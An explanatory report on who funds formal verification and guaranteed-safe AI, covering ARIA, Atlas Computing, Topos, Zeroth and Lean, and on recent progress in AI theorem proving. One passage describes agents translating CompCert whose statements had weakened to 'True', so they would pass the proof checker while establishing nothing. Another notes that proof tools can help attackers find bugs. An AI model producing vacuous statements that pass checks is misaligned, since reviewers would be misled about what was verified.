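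The specification tools attracted more money. In March 2025, *Atlas Computing updates* (Miyazono, 2025) reported a grant to build a prototype that would turn plain-English descriptions of cryptography into formal specifications. The funder was probably Schmidt Sciences, since *Evan Miyazono* (Schmidt Sciences) describes the organization's support for a very similar tool.

Suppose a document requires a bank's server to reject any message it has already accepted. A formal version must specify whether the rule still applies after the server restarts and loses its memory. If the rule doesn't apply then, an attacker could record the message "pay £100", wait for a restart and send it again, and the server would still meet its specification. A useful tool would flag this gap for a person to resolve.

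Open Philanthropy also recommended $100,000 for Atlas to explore topics in technical AI safety and develop proposals for possible future funding, according to Good Ventures' *Atlas Computing*. This was adjacent funding because it covered technical AI safety in general. The grant came under Open Philanthropy's programme for building up work on global catastrophic risks, so researchers interested in formal specifications had at least one way to get Open Philanthropy funding besides the calls for technical research.

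Atlas Computing changed its strategy in August 2025, after Miyazono concluded that formal verification work would fit better in a focused research organisation, a larger nonprofit set up to reach one technical goal. He continued much of that work as a research fellow at Convergent Research, a nonprofit that works with such organisations. Atlas now looks for neglected problems in AI and tries to recruit people to solve them. By February 2026, Miyazono was raising money and hiring for this plan (Miyazono, 2026). He argued that many grantmakers complain about a lack of suitable organisations, as Luke Muehlhauser did at Coefficient Giving.

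One result is a website for CSLib, a project to write the concepts of an undergraduate computer science degree in Lean. Alexandre Rademaker, a researcher at Atlas, is its technical lead. He has also started a project to formalise Amazon Web Services' library for the very-large-number arithmetic that cryptography depends on.

Such a library is a good subject for proof. A processor typically handles 64 binary digits at a time, so the software splits a 2,048-digit binary number into 32 pieces and carries from one piece to the next, as people do in long addition. Suppose a bug appears only when a carry reaches a piece that is all ones. In a random number, a given piece has a 1 in 2⁶⁴ chance of being all ones, or about one in 18 billion billion. Random testing would almost certainly miss the bug, but a proof would have to cover that case.

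Two companies, Earendil, LLC and Theorem, have come out of Atlas's work. Earendil took over Atlas's research on secure hardware for enforcing rules about how AI chips operate, with money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Atlas had hired Jason Gross, who led the "Compact Proofs" research on toy networks, for the ten months of the specification grant. According to a web copy of Atlas Computing's *Sourcing owners for neglected AI risks*, he ran experiments suggesting that current AI could make meaningful progress on verification, then left to start Theorem.

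Neither founder is known to have explained why they chose to form a company rather than a nonprofit. When Atlas launched, Miyazono made it a nonprofit so that anyone who followed good safety practices could use its inventions. He was still willing to help start companies because they can raise more capital. Access to capital probably matters more for Theorem than for Earendil, which began with philanthropic money.

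Theorem's engineers write one specification for a whole type of task to try to avoid writing a new one for every program, according to Theorem's *lf-lean*. Suppose a company wants to move its payroll software to a newer programming language. The new program is correct if it always gives the same result as the old one, so nobody has to describe the tax rules. Theorem tested this approach on translations from Rocq, the proof assistant formerly called Coq, into Lean.

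The same specification works for a program of any size, although the proof may become much harder. But a proven translation also preserves every mistake in the old program, so if the payroll software has always calculated a tax incorrectly, the new version will too. Theorem argues that much of the work on new features is also changing old code without changing what it means. A feature that does something new still needs its own specification.

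### Topos Institute

Topos Institute, in Berkeley, California, uses category theory to study how models and systems fit together, and develops software for building models collaboratively, including CatColab. According to its *FY24 Form 990*, a US tax filing, it employed 19 people during 2023 and spent three-quarters of its budget on pay and benefits in the year to September 2024. In that year its researchers wrote more than 17 articles and gave 15 public talks.

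The table uses figures from ProPublica's *Topos Institute*.

| Year to September | Revenue | Expenses | Surplus or deficit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $256,371 | $89,299 | $167,072 |
| 2021 | $938,060 | $671,858 | $266,202 |
| 2022 | $1,449,330 | $1,131,868 | $317,462 |
| 2023 | $1,973,631 | $1,700,639 | $272,992 |
| 2024 | $1,830,535 | $1,901,519 | −$70,984 |

Donations and grants supplied 97% of the institute's revenue in 2024. Cause IQ, which compiles data from tax filings, lists a $1m grant from Founders Pledge, a charity through which entrepreneurs give, and $50,000 from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. If the $1m arrived within one year, it probably made up at least half of that year's revenue, so losing one donor could force the institute to make large cuts.

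Not all of this money counts as funding for AI safety, because the institute also teaches mathematics and studies the ethics of technology. Its clearest link to safety guarantees is through a separate body, Topos Research UK, where David Jaz Myers leads one of the theory projects in the programme that Ammann now directs. Myers studies how to describe systems made of smaller systems.

Engineers would like to prove things about each part of a system and combine the proofs. If a tank releases at most 5 litres of water a second into a pipe that can safely carry 6, they can conclude that the pipe is safe without studying the tank again. This is harder when the parts affect each other. For example, the proof for a heater might depend on the cooling system working, while the proof for the cooling system depends on the heater never overheating. Each proof may be correct, but together they are circular,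 and both machines could fail at once. A theory of composition has to state when combining such proofs is valid.

### ARIA's opportunity seeds

ARIA also funds 15 projects, which it calls opportunity seeds, outside the main programme. Each has a budget of up to £500,000, so together they can cost at most £7.5m, about 13% of the £59m. ARIA's *Mathematics for Safe AI* lists the projects' titles and leaders but not their results or individual budgets.

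Two of the seeds are benchmarks. Gross leads SFBench for Theorem, with Redwood Research. Mike Dodds and Ledah Casburn of the company Galois lead FV-Spec, a large benchmark for software verification. Such benchmarks became more useful to ARIA once it decided to rely on general-purpose models, because its staff need to know how well those models can write proofs. SFBench and FV-Spec would add to the evidence from the vericoding benchmark that Tegmark's colleagues built.

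Ciaran McCreesh's project is on verification for constraint programming, in which software looks for a solution that satisfies a list of rules. For example, a university might want a timetable in which no student has two exams at once. Anyone can check a timetable that the software finds, but if it reports that none exists, the university needs a proof. Suppose there are three exams and two time slots, and every pair of exams has a student in common. Wherever the first exam goes, the other two must both take the remaining slot, and they clash. With hundreds of exams, the argument may be far too long to read, so a separate program has to check it.

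Joar Skalse, who co-wrote "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI", is investigating whether language models can produce large expert systems, programs that reason from explicit logical rules. If they can, people could inspect the rules instead of the network that wrote them. The approach is close to Tegmark's proposal to turn what networks know into code.

Some seeds have a weaker connection to guarantees. Metaculus, a forecasting company, has one for automated risk estimates, and Timaeus has one for the theory of how networks learn. Alfred Harwood leads another at Dovetail Research. ARIA lists it under the group's own name, which suggests the money supports the group's research in general. The £7.5m limit would therefore overstate direct funding for work on guarantees even if every project received the maximum.

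The seeds can also support researchers whose work no longer fits the main programme. Vanessa Kosoy's theory project at the nonprofit ALTER (the Association of Long Term Existence and Resilience) is closed, but she has an active seed for her research agenda at another group, CORAL. Both projects concern learning theory, the mathematics of what a system can learn from limited data. It is unclear whether ARIA meant the seed to replace the closed project.

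### How Mirco Giacobbe pays his team

ARIA funds Mirco Giacobbe's theory project on supermartingale certificates. It also funds a seed project on verifying AI safety at the hardware level, which he leads with Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester, and the project on privacy-preserving verification, which Pascal Berrang leads and Giacobbe takes part in. All three work at Zeroth Research, a new nonprofit in Birmingham where Giacobbe is chief executive and Berrang is chief technology officer.

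Zeroth is developing a theory of proof certificates for systems with random behaviour, and software that works out what has to be proved and then checks the certificates. Manifund is a website where donors fund individual projects. Its page *Developing the software infrastructure to make AI systems safe, with formal guarantees* lists nine people at Zeroth and collaborators at the FBK research centre in Trento, Italy. It also lists £1,168,007 from ARIA, which it does not break down by project.

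The team considers the "curse of dimensionality" its biggest challenge. If a verifier divides the range of each measurement into 10 regions, a system with three measurements has 1,000 combinations to check, and one with 20 has 10²⁰. Checking them all at a billion a second would take about 3,200 years, so the researchers need methods that deal with many combinations at once. They cite earlier results in automatic control and hardware design as evidence that certificates can help, and the new project is meant to test certificates at a larger scale.

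One of the papers Giacobbe cites extends supermartingales to systems that change continuously instead of in steps. The certificate V must then have an average rate of change of zero or less. For example, let x be how many degrees a room is from its target temperature. The heating brings x towards zero at a rate of x degrees a minute, while random disturbances of strength 1 push it either way. If V = x², its average rate of change is

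**−2x² + 1**

Two degrees from the target, this is −7, so V falls. Half a degree away, it is +0.5 because the random pushes outweigh the heating. V = x² can therefore help prove that the room usually returns close to its target, but not that the temperature settles exactly there.

On Manifund, Giacobbe asked for a cash float so that Zeroth could pay salaries, bills and subcontractors on time. He wrote that payments on two existing projects were "in arrears", which could mean that they were late or that the funder pays only after the work is done. He did not name the funder, so the remark is not evidence that ARIA had missed a payment.

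Manifund's *Mirco Giacobbe* records one donation of $128,000 from an unnamed donor and a withdrawal of the whole sum about a month later. Longterm Wiki (2026) dates the grant to 20 November 2025. The grant counts as direct funding because it supports formal certificates for AI safety, but it is only about 8% of what Zeroth listed from ARIA.

Even so, a float can be important. If nine people cost £6,000 a month each, the payroll is £54,000 a month, and $128,000 (about £98,000) covers less than two months. If a funder paid every three months in arrears, the team would need £162,000 before the first payment. A university can usually cover such a gap from other income, but a new nonprofit can run out of cash even with a large award.

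### Monthly seminars for $10,000 a year

The Guaranteed Safe AI Seminars need much less money. Orpheus Lummis has organised them since April 2024 through Horizon Omega, a Canadian nonprofit. Each seminar lasts an hour, half of it for discussion (Lummis, 2025, *Speaker recommendations for the Guaranteed Safe AI Seminars*). Speakers have included Yoshua Bengio and Steve Omohundro.

In Manifund's *Guaranteed Safe AI Seminars 2026*, Lummis set out what he could do at three levels of funding:

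- With no money, he would continue the series occasionally, without a fixed schedule.
- With $10,000, he would commit to 12 monthly seminars. Most of the money would pay for the organiser's time.
- With $30,000, he would also hold a debate and four networking events, build a website that collects research, and hire a part-time second organiser.

The $10,000 plan works out at about $830 a seminar. With 15 to 25 people attending live, that is $33 to $56 per person, and each recording gets another 80 to 200 views within three months. One supporter wrote that the series is especially valuable because training programmes such as MATS give little attention to guaranteed safety. The attendance figures show steady interest, but not whether the seminars have led to new research.

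Lummis had raised nothing in the year before he applied. In 2024 the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants from pooled donations, had given about $6,000 for six months of seminars. Longterm Wiki's *Guaranteed Safe AI Seminars 2026* lists a $30,000 grant, but the site has flagged that entry for attention, and the figure may be what Lummis requested, not what he received.

The series was still running in May 2026, when *GSAI Seminar May 2026* (Lummis, 2026) announced a talk by Gagandeep Singh of the University of Illinois, who works on formal guarantees for leading AI models, including language models. The invitation lists Open Philanthropy as one of his funders but gives no sum or purpose. Open Philanthropy may therefore have supported more work on guarantees than its known direct grants show.

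### Public and private grant terms

ARIA gives small groups larger awards than most of the private donors here, but also attaches more conditions.

| Term | ARIA | Private donors |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Up to £500,000 for a seed; £1,168,007 in all listed by Zeroth | From about $6,000 for six months of seminars to $1m for Topos Institute |
| Overheads | Normally pays a project's full cost | At most 10% of direct costs in Open Philanthropy's 2025 call |
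| Location | Usually requires more than half the work to be in the UK | Supported these groups in the US, the UK and Canada |
| Ownership | Open licences for tooling; applications teams can own what they build | No common rule; Atlas chose to make its inventions widely available |

How a funder treats overheads can matter more than the size of its grant. In the year to September 2024, Topos Institute spent $1,250,758 on its programmes and $650,761 on everything else, such as management and fundraising. If funders covered all its programme costs but capped overheads at 10% of those costs, their grants would pay for $125,076 of the $650,761. The institute would need unrestricted donations for the other $525,685. This comparison is rough, since US tax forms and Open Philanthropy may classify costs differently.

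Private funding isn't always faster than public funding. Giacobbe received a donation and withdrew it about a month later. ARIA's latest cybersecurity round allowed up to two months between the deadline and a contract, about as long as Open Philanthropy expected to spend on full proposals in 2025. A small group may wait longer for a suitable call to open, though ARIA accepts applications for seed funding on a rolling basis.

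ARIA's location rule can affect how a group organises itself. ARIA's award for Myers's project went to Topos Research UK, not to the institute in Berkeley. Private donors can support an American, British or Canadian group without asking it to move, but they may face different tax rules in each country.

The open-licence rule suits nonprofits such as Atlas, which want others to use their tools. It would be a bigger problem for a company that planned to charge for the same software. ARIA's ownership terms for cybersecurity teams partly avoid this problem.

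Public money isn't always easier to trace than private money. Manifund shows the exact sum Giacobbe received but not who gave it. ARIA is a government agency, but its public lists of theory projects and seeds don't show how much each team received. US tax filings show a nonprofit's total income and spending, which helps outsiders judge how long it could survive without a new grant.

A funder's change of plan is a greater risk for small groups than for universities. Ammann's programme has closed Kosoy's theory project at ALTER and another at the Glasgow Lab for AI Verification. A professor whose project closes usually still has a university salary, but a small nonprofit may have to lay off staff. Topos Institute had net assets of $954,745 in September 2024, about six months of spending.

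Zeroth could face this problem when Safeguarded AI ends in November 2027. ARIA supplied about 92% of the money recorded on Zeroth's Manifund page and account. Giacobbe wrote that the float would help Zeroth continue beyond the current project, but it would cover less than two months of the payroll in the example.

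## Philanthropy for AI in mathematics

Theorem and Atlas Computing use proof assistants that others built. Donors who want to advance mathematics have funded much of the recent work on one of these, Lean, as well as AI systems that write Lean proofs. Their gifts could make it cheaper to verify software and perhaps AI systems, although that is seldom the donors' main purpose.

### From a gift for mathematics to verified software

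An AI that proves theorems needs a proof assistant to check its work and a library of definitions and earlier theorems to build on. The proof assistant Lean has such a library, Mathlib, which anyone can use and contribute to. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) says most AI theorem proving now uses Lean because it has a single language, a deep mathematical library, and software that lets an AI agent inspect an unfinished proof.

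Researchers can then train a model by trial and error. If the model has a 2% chance of proving a statement on each attempt, it has an 87% chance of finding at least one proof in 100 independent attempts. The kernel identifies that proof without a person marking the attempts. The researchers train the model on the successful proof and move on to harder statements. This method needs a large supply of formal statements, so donors also pay for datasets.

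Proofs about software often depend on small mathematical facts. For example, proving that a program never reads past the end of a list can require proving that a counter always stays below the list's length. A model trained on theorems about whole numbers may be able to prove such facts. Galois, which sells formal verification, argues in *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* that AI can now automate the most difficult and time-consuming parts of the work.

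### Where the chain can break

Mathematicians usually know exactly what they want to prove. Mathlib already contained a statement of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, and experts had vetted it. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the hypothesis. Volunteers confirmed that his theorem matched Mathlib's statement, ran several independent proof checkers and certified the result the next day, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

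Metz reports in *Cyber Defence* that several start-ups are applying the techniques behind recent mathematical results to software. He adds that someone must write the specifications first, and that software is much messier than mathematics. For example, no library contains a vetted statement of everything a hospital's dosing software should do, let alone a model of how each patient will respond.

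This limits how much money better provers can save. Suppose a software project takes ten person-years, seven for the proofs and three for the specification. If AI cuts the proof work to a tenth, the total falls to 0.7 + 3 = 3.7 person-years, a saving of 63%. For a power grid, the proofs might take two person-years and the world model and specification eight. The same AI would reduce that total to 8.2 person-years, a saving of only 18%, unless it could also help with the modelling.

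Skill in Lean may not carry over fully to other tools either, such as Dafny, which leaves more of the proof to an automatic solver. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* reported that the company's model Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries in a project with Theorem. The team checked these proofs in Rocq, not Lean, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*. It is unclear how much of Claude's skill came from training on mathematics.

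Claude wrote the specifications for that project by converting existing tests, which feed a program many inputs to see whether it crashes. Almost any program should avoid crashing, so this requirement is easy to write down. The project is therefore good evidence that AI can verify generic security properties, but weak evidence that it can verify requirements specific to one system.

### Who pays for Lean

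Leonardo de Moura created Lean at Microsoft. In July 2023 a nonprofit, the Lean Focused Research Organization (Lean FRO), began a five-year mission to make Lean easier to use, more automated and better suited to large projects. The first donors were the Simons Foundation International, the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and Richard Merkin, according to Lean FRO (2023).

The Sloan Foundation supported a separate organisation because it had found that universities' usual structures and incentives don't suit this kind of work. Focused research organisations disband after a few years, and Lean FRO hopes Lean can support itself by then. If it can't, people who rely on Lean for their proofs will need someone else to maintain it.

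In 2025 Alex Gerko, the founder of XTX Markets, gave $5m each to Lean FRO and Mathlib, according to Renaissance Philanthropy's *Lean FRO and Mathlib receive $10M from XTX Markets Founder Alex Gerko*. Lean FRO's share is mainly for tools that connect formal proofs with ordinary mathematical writing. Mathlib's share is for expanding the library, including with definitions useful for programming. Mathlib's share also paid to set up Renaissance Philanthropy's Mathlib Initiative, which hires professional reviewers because volunteers could not keep up as the library grew.

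Reviewers matter because the kernel doesn't check whether a definition means what its author intended. Suppose a contributor defines a prime as a positive whole number divisible only by 1 and itself, forgetting to exclude 1. The kernel would accept this definition, but 6 could then be written as a product of primes in several ways, such as 2 × 3 and 1 × 2 × 3. People who write software specifications face the same problem, and they can build on Mathlib only if its definitions are right.

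Charles Hoskinson, the founder of the cryptocurrency Cardano, made a larger gift to formal mathematics than Gerko did. He gave Carnegie Mellon University $20m for a centre that studies how computers can help people discover and check proofs, according to CoinDesk's *Cardano's Charles Hoskinson donates $20m to build math center*.

### The AI for Math Fund

XTX Markets and Renaissance Philanthropy launched the AI for Math Fund in December 2024 with $9.2m (Renaissance Philanthropy, 2024). They invited proposals for software tools, datasets, field building and high-risk ideas. Applicants sent a short form by 10 January 2025, and those who passed then wrote full proposals, according to *AI for Math Fund announcement* (Constantin, 2024). The fund's advisers included the mathematician Terence Tao, a Fields Medallist.

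Renaissance Philanthropy's AI for Math Fund looks for projects that would help the whole field but that no single university or company has enough reason to pay for. Its first round grew to $18m for 29 projects, an average of about $620,000 each. The winning projects' titles mostly concern mathematics and theorem proving, and only one mentions programs.

In March 2026 Renaissance Philanthropy and XTX Markets committed another $13.5m, bringing the total to $31.5m. They set aside $3m for micro-grants and other field-building, and $10.5m for a new round of grants, which would fund about 17 projects at the earlier average grant size. Individuals and teams anywhere in the world could apply for $100,000 to $1m over 12 to 24 months, with decisions due in August 2026. The fund also accepts applications year-round for seed grants of up to $100,000.

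Teams funded in the 2026 round must make their code, data and results openly available, so people who verify software can use them for free. One product of the fund is *Pythagoras-Prover* (2026), an AI system that writes proofs in Lean. In another project, David Roe and Andrew Sutherland at MIT aim to connect Mathlib with a large number theory database, according to MIT News. The prover is much more likely than the database to help someone verify software.

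### Two projects close to software verification

Pedro Ribeiro and Frank Soboczenski received £114,000 to study whether language models can prove the mathematical conjectures that engineers rely on when checking software, according to the University of York's *Researchers receive £114k For new AI project* (2025). They are interested in reactive programs, such as robot software, which keep responding to their surroundings.

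The project uses lattice theory, which studies certain kinds of ordering. Engineers can order specifications by how strict they are. For example, "stop within one second of seeing an obstacle" is stricter than "stop within two seconds", because every robot that stops within one second also stops within two. Engineers can use general theorems about this ordering to determine when they can safely replace one part of a program with another that meets a stricter specification, without verifying the whole program again.

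Some plausible conjectures about programs are false. For example, two programs that each reply to every message they receive can still stop working when an engineer connects them, because each may wait forever for the other to send the first message. Ribeiro considers disproving a conjecture just as important as proving it, because a disproof lets engineers correct the mistake before they release the software.

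The fund gave a much larger award, about $1m, to Copilots for Isabelle, which Andrei Popescu leads at the University of Sheffield with colleagues in Copenhagen and London. Isabelle is an older proof assistant than Lean, and engineers used it to verify the seL4 operating-system core.

Popescu's team wants the software to learn from the structure of earlier proofs. Suppose an engineer has proved that adding 1 to every number in a list doesn't change the list's length, and later needs to prove that adding 1 to every number in a branching tree doesn't change the tree's size. The two proofs have much the same structure, because both operations change the contents but not the shape. Software that recognised this could adapt the old proof, and Isabelle would still check every step.

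Together, these awards make up about 6% of the $18m. Other projects may help too, such as EPFL's *Advancing Mathematics with AI*, which describes a team that includes specialists in formal verification.

### Prizes and datasets

XTX Markets also set up the AI Mathematical Olympiad Prize to encourage AI that can solve competition problems. A prize pays for results, so the donor doesn't have to judge which proposal will work. But teams have to find the money for their research first, and most won't win.

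The first progress prize, worth $131,072, went to Project Numina, a nonprofit that publishes data and models for AI in mathematics. XTX Markets later gave Numina a €3m grant. Numina wants to publish up to a million formal problems and proofs, and expected the grant to cover up to 100,000 of them. If the whole grant went on that work, each one would cost at least €30, and a million would cost €30m at the same rate.

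The grant is more closely connected to verification than the prize is. A model trained on formal proofs can help software engineers verify programs, whereas a model that solves competition problems in ordinary language may still be poor at writing proofs that a kernel will accept.

### What the donors say they want

When XTX Markets launched the AI for Math Fund, Gerko said he wanted to give mathematicians the tools they need. Tom Kalil, chief executive of Renaissance Philanthropy, told Bloomberg Law that the ultimate goal was a digital assistant for mathematicians (*Billionaire Gerko's XTX Markets Pours Millions Into AI for Math*, 2024).

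In the launch announcement, Kalil said that combining AI and mathematics could advance fundamental mathematics, "the reasoning capability of AI systems, and the synthesis of verifiable code". In Imperial College London's *Generous donation to advance AI for mathematics*, he also said it could strengthen hardware and software security. Lean FRO's vision for Lean also includes software and hardware verification.

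None of these statements mentions AI safety as an aim, but the fund's call appeared on LessWrong as *Announcement AI for Math Fund*, so AI safety researchers had a chance to apply. Ribeiro comes closest when he says his project could help engineers build safe robots, but that is his own hope, not the donors'.

Other donors have also put mathematicians' needs first. In October 2026 the Simons Foundation, Anthropic and OpenAI committed $15m in funding and resources to help mathematicians evaluate AI-assisted results and learn to use new tools, according to NDTV's *Simons Foundation, Anthropic, OpenAI Commit Rs 142 Crore To Help Mathematicians* (2026). Some of this work could lead to better ways to review AI-written proofs, but it is even further from verifying an AI system.

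### Whether this money supports guaranteed safety

These gifts arguably count as funding for provable and guaranteed-safe AI, because a tool can be useful whatever the donor intended. ARIA now relies on general-purpose AI to find proofs, and the Lean FRO team has already used such AI to write and verify a compression library. Improvements to Lean help both mathematicians and software engineers. Without these donations, a safety programme might have had to fund the same basic work itself.

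Gifts for AI in mathematics are best treated as adjacent funding and kept out of the direct total for safety funding, because most of the money pays for things safety researchers don't especially need. A formal theorem about number theory can't be used to predict how a power grid behaves or to define what counts as harm. Counting the first round of the AI for Math Fund in full would add $18m to private funding for safety guarantees, more than three times Open Philanthropy's $5m grant for the NSF programme, even though few of the projects concern software.

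Better provers may also make AI more capable in dangerous ways. A model that has learned to keep track of a long proof may also be better at planning a cyberattack or designing more powerful AI, though Kalil and Numina both present better AI reasoning as a benefit. Verification can also help attackers. While trying to prove the 123 libraries secure, Claude found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years, and an attacker could use the same method to look for bugs to exploit.

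How much a gift adds to the benefit or the danger depends on what companies would have done without it. AxiomMath, which develops AI for mathematics, raised $200m in a single round, according to UA.News' *AxiomMath announces verification of the Stacks Project*. With so much commercial money available, a donor who pays for another prover may do little to speed up AI or advance verification.

Companies have less reason to pay people to review definitions in a free library or maintain a kernel that their competitors also use. This work also adds less to AI capabilities than a new reasoning model does. Of the gifts for mathematics, those to Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative can therefore most reasonably be counted as indirect support for guaranteed safety.

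## How progress in AI theorem proving changed funders' plans

In early 2024, when Dalrymple published his programme thesis, no AI system had reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the top mathematics contest for school students. By November 2026, AI had helped a mathematician prove the Riemann hypothesis, and AI agents had rebuilt a verified compiler in six weeks under one expert's direction. Over the same period, ARIA dropped its plan to fund the training of AI that finds proofs, while venture investors put hundreds of millions of dollars into companies building such systems.

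### How an AI prover learns

At each point in a proof, Lean displays the goal, the statement still to be proved. The prover, usually a language model, proposes a step. Lean either rejects it with an error message or replaces the goal with simpler ones. When no goals are left, Lean's kernel checks the finished proof. Some provers explore many possible steps, as a chess program explores moves, while others write a whole proof and try again if Lean rejects it.

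Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*, describe a prover from the Chinese company DeepSeek that learned from theorems broken into smaller statements. Suppose the theorem is that the sum of two even numbers, a and b, is even. A large model might write this outline:

- a = 2k for some whole number k.
- b = 2m for some whole number m.
- a + b = 2(k + m).

Each line has a placeholder where its proof should go. A much smaller model tries to prove the lines one at a time, which takes less computation than using the large model for the whole search. If it proves every line, these proofs combine into a complete proof. The researchers began training the new prover with hundreds of proofs made this way, together with the large model's reasoning.

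Next, the prover was trained by trial and error. In each round it wrote 32 proofs for each of 256 theorems. A proof earned a reward of 1 if Lean accepted it and 0 if not, and the training method compared each reward with the average for that theorem. If 4 of the 32 proofs succeed, the average is 4/32 = 0.125, so a successful proof is 0.875 above average and a failed one is 0.125 below. Training makes the model more likely to write proofs like the successful ones. If all 32 succeed or all fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from that theorem. The researchers therefore chose theorems that were difficult but possible for the model to prove.

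*Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind used a language model to translate about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean, so that it had enough theorems to train its prover, AlphaProof. AlphaProof could also train on variations of a hard problem before trying the original again. A translation error does little harm in training, because a correct proof of the wrong statement is still useful training data, but it does much more harm when people rely on the result.

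### From school problems to open questions

AlphaProof and a companion system for geometry solved four of the six problems at the 2024 IMO, enough for a silver medal. In April 2025, DeepSeek's prover solved 82.4% of a test of 244 problems, many from school competitions, with 32 attempts at each problem. With 8,192 attempts at each, 256 times as many, it solved 88.9%, only about 16 more problems. It also solved 49 of 658 harder problems from the Putnam, an annual competition for university students.

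*Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that two AI systems, AxiomProver from the start-up AxiomMath and the open-source Numina-Lean-Agent, each solved all 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam competition in Lean.

Two systems reached gold-medal standard on the 2025 IMO problems. Aristotle, from the start-up Harmonic, wrote its proofs in Lean, while an experimental OpenAI model wrote them in ordinary language and scored 35 out of 42, as marked by three former medallists. An OpenAI researcher said the model had received "very little IMO-specific work", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025). This was early evidence that general-purpose models might not need specialised training to become good at proofs. ARIA stopped the selection for its machine-learning award four months later.

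In 2026 the same kind of model began producing research results. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented results on ten long-standing problems, each with a Lean proof. It put the cost of the tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) at roughly $2,000. The wording suggests a total for all ten, but Willison (2026) took it to mean $2,000 each. He also noted that OpenAI hadn't said how many other problems it had paid to attempt without solving them.

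When OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of results in October, it disclosed that it had given an unreleased model about 4,000 problems and that an average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. By contrast, its earlier work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, used a large group of agents and reportedly cost millions of dollars, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*.

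Only about 42% of the main results have a formal proof, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after the release because of a sign error, and revised 14 others. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the mathematicians who advised OpenAI on the release have not endorsed the findings. Anyone can use the kernel to check the formal proofs, but specialists still have to confirm that each one proves the result stated in its manuscript.

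Outsiders have checked the Riemann hypothesis proof much more thoroughly. Two of the programs the Lean and Mathlib volunteers used have themselves been proved unable to accept an incorrect proof, as Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, repeated the checks and found no errors, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

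Even so, the Oxford mathematician James Maynard noted in International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that nobody yet fully understands the argument. Mathematicians find this unsatisfying because they want to know why a theorem is true. This lack of understanding would matter much less for a safety guarantee, because its users don't need to follow the proof.

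### Writing the right statement

AI now writes formal statements faster than people check them. *EconCSLib* (2026) describes a project that used AI to translate 24 research papers in economics and computing into 986,391 lines of Lean, with 20 of the papers translated completely. Lean accepts the proofs, but people have done little to confirm that the Lean statements match the papers, a task the project's researchers call expensive.

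AI models often write correct specifications for short programs. In an experiment summarised by ScienceToStartup (2026), Claude wrote arguably valid specifications for 98.8% of the problems in a benchmark called CLEVER. But if a larger program needed 100 specifications, and each had a 98.8% chance of being valid independently of the others, the chance that all of them were valid would be 0.988¹⁰⁰, or about 30%.

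Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026, *CompCert4Lean*) found many such mistakes when they used AI agents to move the verified C compiler CompCert from Rocq to Lean. The agents translated the definitions and theorem statements first and left most of the proofs for later. Other agents then reviewed the translation and found 1,091 theorems whose statements had become "True". Lean can always prove "True", so the kernel would have accepted all of these theorems, even though proving them would have established nothing about the compiler.

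A later mistake made a statement too strong instead, because the translation of a theorem about rounded numbers left out two of its assumptions. The agents could not prove it, found a counterexample and restored the assumptions. Failed proofs tend to expose overly strong statements in this way, but better provers will not expose overly weak ones, which are easier to prove than the correct versions.

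### Verifying real software

Wang and colleagues' compiler is also the strongest evidence that AI can do verification on a large scale. One expert directed the agents for about six weeks, and the agents wrote 391,963 lines of Lean and completed all 4,908 proofs on the project's list. Of the expert's 1,071 messages, 951 organised the work and only three gave technical direction.

The agents used at least 83.5 billion tokens. About 59% of these went to reviewing and repairing definitions and statements, more than twice the share for the main stage of proof writing. The researchers later thought they could have stopped reviewing sooner.

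The recorded tokens would cost about $74,000 at illustrative prices of $5 per million tokens for new input, $0.50 for cached input and $30 for output. Most of them were cached input, which is text the model had already processed and which companies sell more cheaply. The full cost would be higher because some sessions had no usage records and the estimate excludes the expert's time.

Wang and colleagues estimate that CompCert's developers spent several dozen person-years working out its design and proofs, all of which the agents could consult. The result therefore doesn't mean that anyone can now verify a new compiler for $74,000.

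The agents then did some original work. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 24 hours to improve the new compiler without breaking its proof of correctness. It added three optimisations, with proofs. The compiled programs took 11.7% less time to run than those from the original CompCert, but about twice as long to compile. Given the same time with the Rocq version, the model reduced running time by only 2.3%. The researchers tried this only once with each version, so the results are weak evidence that Lean itself made the difference.

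Microsoft has used similar methods on software it sells. Ho, Fournet and colleagues verified 16,700 lines of code for SymCrypt, the main cryptographic library in Windows (*Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean*, 2026). Some of this code is in use and some is experimental. The verification took 237,000 lines of Lean, about 14 for every line of code.

They give a simplified example from an encryption algorithm. A function has to find the remainder when a number below 6,658 is divided by 3,329, without using division. It multiplies the number by 1,290,168, drops the last 32 binary digits to get a quotient, and subtracts 3,329 times the quotient from the original number. For 5,000, the quotient is 1 and the answer is 5,000 − 3,329 = 1,671. The theorem is that the function gives the right answer for every number in the range and that no step produces a number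 too large or too small for the computer to store.

Ho and colleagues initially needed about six months to verify one part of an algorithm. An AI agent can now formalise, write and verify a whole additional algorithm in about a week, and people then spend a few days reviewing it. The researchers do not credit AI alone for the time saved, because they also improved their tools. Cryptography is also a favourable case, since public standards already specify exactly what each algorithm should compute.

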